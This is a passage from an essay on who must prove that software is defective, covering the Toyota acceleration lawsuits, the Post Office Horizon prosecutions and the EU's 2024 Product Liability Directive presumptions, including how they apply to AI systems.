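Outside court, failing to look for the defect seems to weaken a person's right to keep insisting that a system is defective more than her right to say so in the first place. A merchant who finds unequal totals may say at once that the ledger is wrong. If he refuses the clerk's offer to go through it with him, he still has his evidence, but he can hardly go on repeating the accusation for months. Going through the ledger might also have strengthened his case or revealed his own mistake. OPERA's critics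 were in a better position, since they couldn't inspect the cables themselves and the team that could was already searching.

### A software fault that the experts hadn't pinpointed

An engineer inspecting a car can often see a loose wire, but a software fault may leave no physical trace, so inspecting the car may not help much.

Toyota faced hundreds of claims that its cars had accelerated by themselves. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge will allow Toyota lawsuit to proceed* (2010), the company asked Judge James Selna to dismiss a class action, arguing that the owners hadn't identified a defect. Selna tentatively ruled that the case could continue. At that stage he had to decide only whether the owners' allegations would make Toyota liable if they were true.

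The question came up again in the case of Ida St. John, an 83-year-old whose 2005 Camry crashed in Georgia in April 2009. She testified that the car sped up when she took her foot off the brake, and that the brakes then failed to stop it, according to Midpage's *In re Toyota Motor Corp*. Before the ruling, both sides produced experts on her health, the brakes, corrosion in the throttle and the car's software. In October 2013 Selna let the case go to trial although her experts hadn't pinpointed a software fault that caused the crash. He allowed her claims of defective design and failure to warn but threw out those of negligence and defective manufacturing, Claims Journal (2013) reports.

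One of her experts, the software engineer Michael Barr, had tried to be more specific in a report on what he called Toyota's "Full Throttle Bug". The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California struck out the report in August, in *St. John v. Toyota Motor Sales, U.S.A., Inc* (2013). It had arrived four months after the deadline, OC Weekly reports, and Selna wrote that the plaintiffs couldn't use the "umbrella term 'software defects'" to bring in a new defect so late.

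St. John's side could therefore argue that there was an unidentified fault, but not that it was the one Barr thought he had identified. Toyota's engineers needed time to test a specific accusation, and nobody can prepare a defence against every bug a program might contain. Making a general charge doesn't entitle the accuser to add the details at any time, though this restriction looks perverse if the only aim is to find out what happened.

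Trained models raise a further problem for the malfunction theory. The ALI Adviser's *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* argues that American law now treats a malfunction as a departure from what the manufacturer plainly intended. This test works for an airbag, which should open under definite physical conditions, but according to the article it fits AI software badly. It is hard to say whether a chatbot's bad answer departs from its maker's intentions if nobody has written down what every answer should be. The rule in Coates would add to the difficulty, because the owner of a faulty model may have a complete copy to inspect and still have no way to find the cause.

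### The Post Office and its computer

In Britain, prosecutors used a presumption about computers against people who suspected a fault but couldn't identify one. From around 2000, the Post Office recorded its branches' transactions on Horizon, an accounting system made by Fujitsu. Self-employed subpostmasters ran many of these branches, and the Post Office held them responsible for shortfalls. If Horizon showed that a branch should have £50,000 in cash and the subpostmaster could find only £40,000, somebody might have stolen the money or made a mistake, or Horizon might be wrong.

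Until 2000, a party in an English criminal trial who relied on a computer's records had to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament abolished that requirement because it seemed burdensome and out of date. Courts then applied an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary. A defendant who blamed Horizon therefore had to produce some evidence of a fault, but Fujitsu held the records of known faults.

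Seema Misra ran a Post Office branch in Surrey. At her trial in 2010, she blamed the Horizon accounting system for a shortfall of about £74,000, but her side couldn't show which fault had caused it. The jury convicted her of theft and she went to prison. Courts across the United Kingdom convicted more than 900 people in cases involving Horizon, and the Post Office itself had brought most of the prosecutions.

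Even if Horizon was reliable overall, that wouldn't have justified these convictions. Suppose there are 10,000 branches, and each year Horizon wrongly shows a large shortfall at 20 of them while thieves cause a large shortfall at another 10. Horizon is then right at 99.8 per cent of branches, but wrong in two-thirds of the cases that investigators see. It may be sensible to presume that an ordinary computer record is correct, but that presumption doesn't carry over to a record that someone disputes because the money doesn't match.

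In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser ruled in Bates v Post Office, a civil case brought by about 550 subpostmasters, that bugs, errors and defects in Horizon had caused false shortfalls many times. He found that the original version, in use until 2010, was "not remotely robust". Its replacement was slightly better but still had many faults, and only the version introduced in 2017 was far more reliable. He also found that Fujitsu's staff could change a branch's accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge. The claimants' expert could identify particular bugs because he had access to Fujitsu's internal records, which earlier defendants had not seen.

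The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption about computers in criminal cases. The scope of any reform is hard to decide because text messages and breath tests also come from machines, and few trials could finish if prosecutors had to prove that each machine worked.

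In a criminal trial, a reasonable doubt about the shortfall should have been enough to acquit, so most defendants didn't need to prove that Horizon was defective. Someone can have good grounds for doubting a figure without being able to assert that the software is faulty. Courts required evidence of a fault before they would take that doubt seriously, which gave people accused of theft a burden much like the witness requirement.

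### Presumptions of defectiveness in the European Union

European lawmakers have instead shifted some of the burden to manufacturers. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It counts software as a product, except for free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a business. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. In deciding this, courts must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after its sale. According to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Erste Lesung zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), the German government says its new law covers manufacturers of AI systems.

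Article 10 begins by requiring the injured person to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But a court must presume that the product is defective if:

- the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence after the claimant has made a plausible case,
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or
- the claimant shows that an "obvious malfunction" caused the damage during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances.

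The malfunction rule closely resembles res ipsa loquitur. The disclosure rule rests on fairness as well as evidence. A company with documents that clear its product will usually produce them, so withholding them is some sign of a defect, but the presumption is also a penalty that keeps companies from benefiting when they hide evidence. Germany's version reflects its role as a penalty. German courts can also order suppliers and other outsiders to disclose evidence, but A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) notes that an outsider's refusal doesn't create a presumption against the manufacturer.

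Another rule in Article 10 covers claimants who face "excessive difficulties", particularly because the product is technically complex. If such a claimant shows that the product is likely to be defective, the court must presume that it is. This matters in countries where showing that something is likely isn't normally enough to prove it. German civil judges, for example, ordinarily have to be convinced of a fact, not just find it more probable than not. The rule lets these claimants win on weaker evidence than others need. The National Law Review reports that the directive justifies this partly on the ground that manufacturers "are better informed than the injured person".

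The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. He can also escape liability by proving that the defect probably didn't exist when he put the product on the market, unless the defect is in software that remains under the manufacturer's control, including its updates. Coates, by contrast, had to show that the defect was original. Even so, she would probably have fared no better in Europe, because the right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product goes on the market and her car was 14 years old.

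In a 2015 case about pacemakers and implanted defibrillators, the EU's Court of Justice went further than inferring a defect from a failure. It held that if a group of devices has a significantly higher failure rate than normal, a court may treat every device in the group as defective. Mondaq's *Defective by Design* explains that nobody has to prove that a particular patient's device is faulty. The abnormally high risk of failure is itself the defect, because it makes the device less safe than the patient is entitled to expect.

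The directive applies to products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed the original wording, "after 9 December", which would have excluded products released that day, to "after 8 December". Member states must have the rules in their national law by 9 December. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), written less than four months before that deadline, lists three states that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve with draft laws, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no visible progress. Germany, one of the twelve, published its finished law on 27 October.

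National versions of the directive may differ on how hard it must be to identify a defect before a court will presume one. Reed Smith reports that the Finnish and Swedish drafts use less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", although the directive generally forbids states to be stricter or more lenient than its text. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reports that a business group has asked the European Commission for guidance on the presumptions. Without that guidance, a court in Helsinki might presume that a program is defective when a court in Berlin, given the same evidence, would still require the claimant to prove it.
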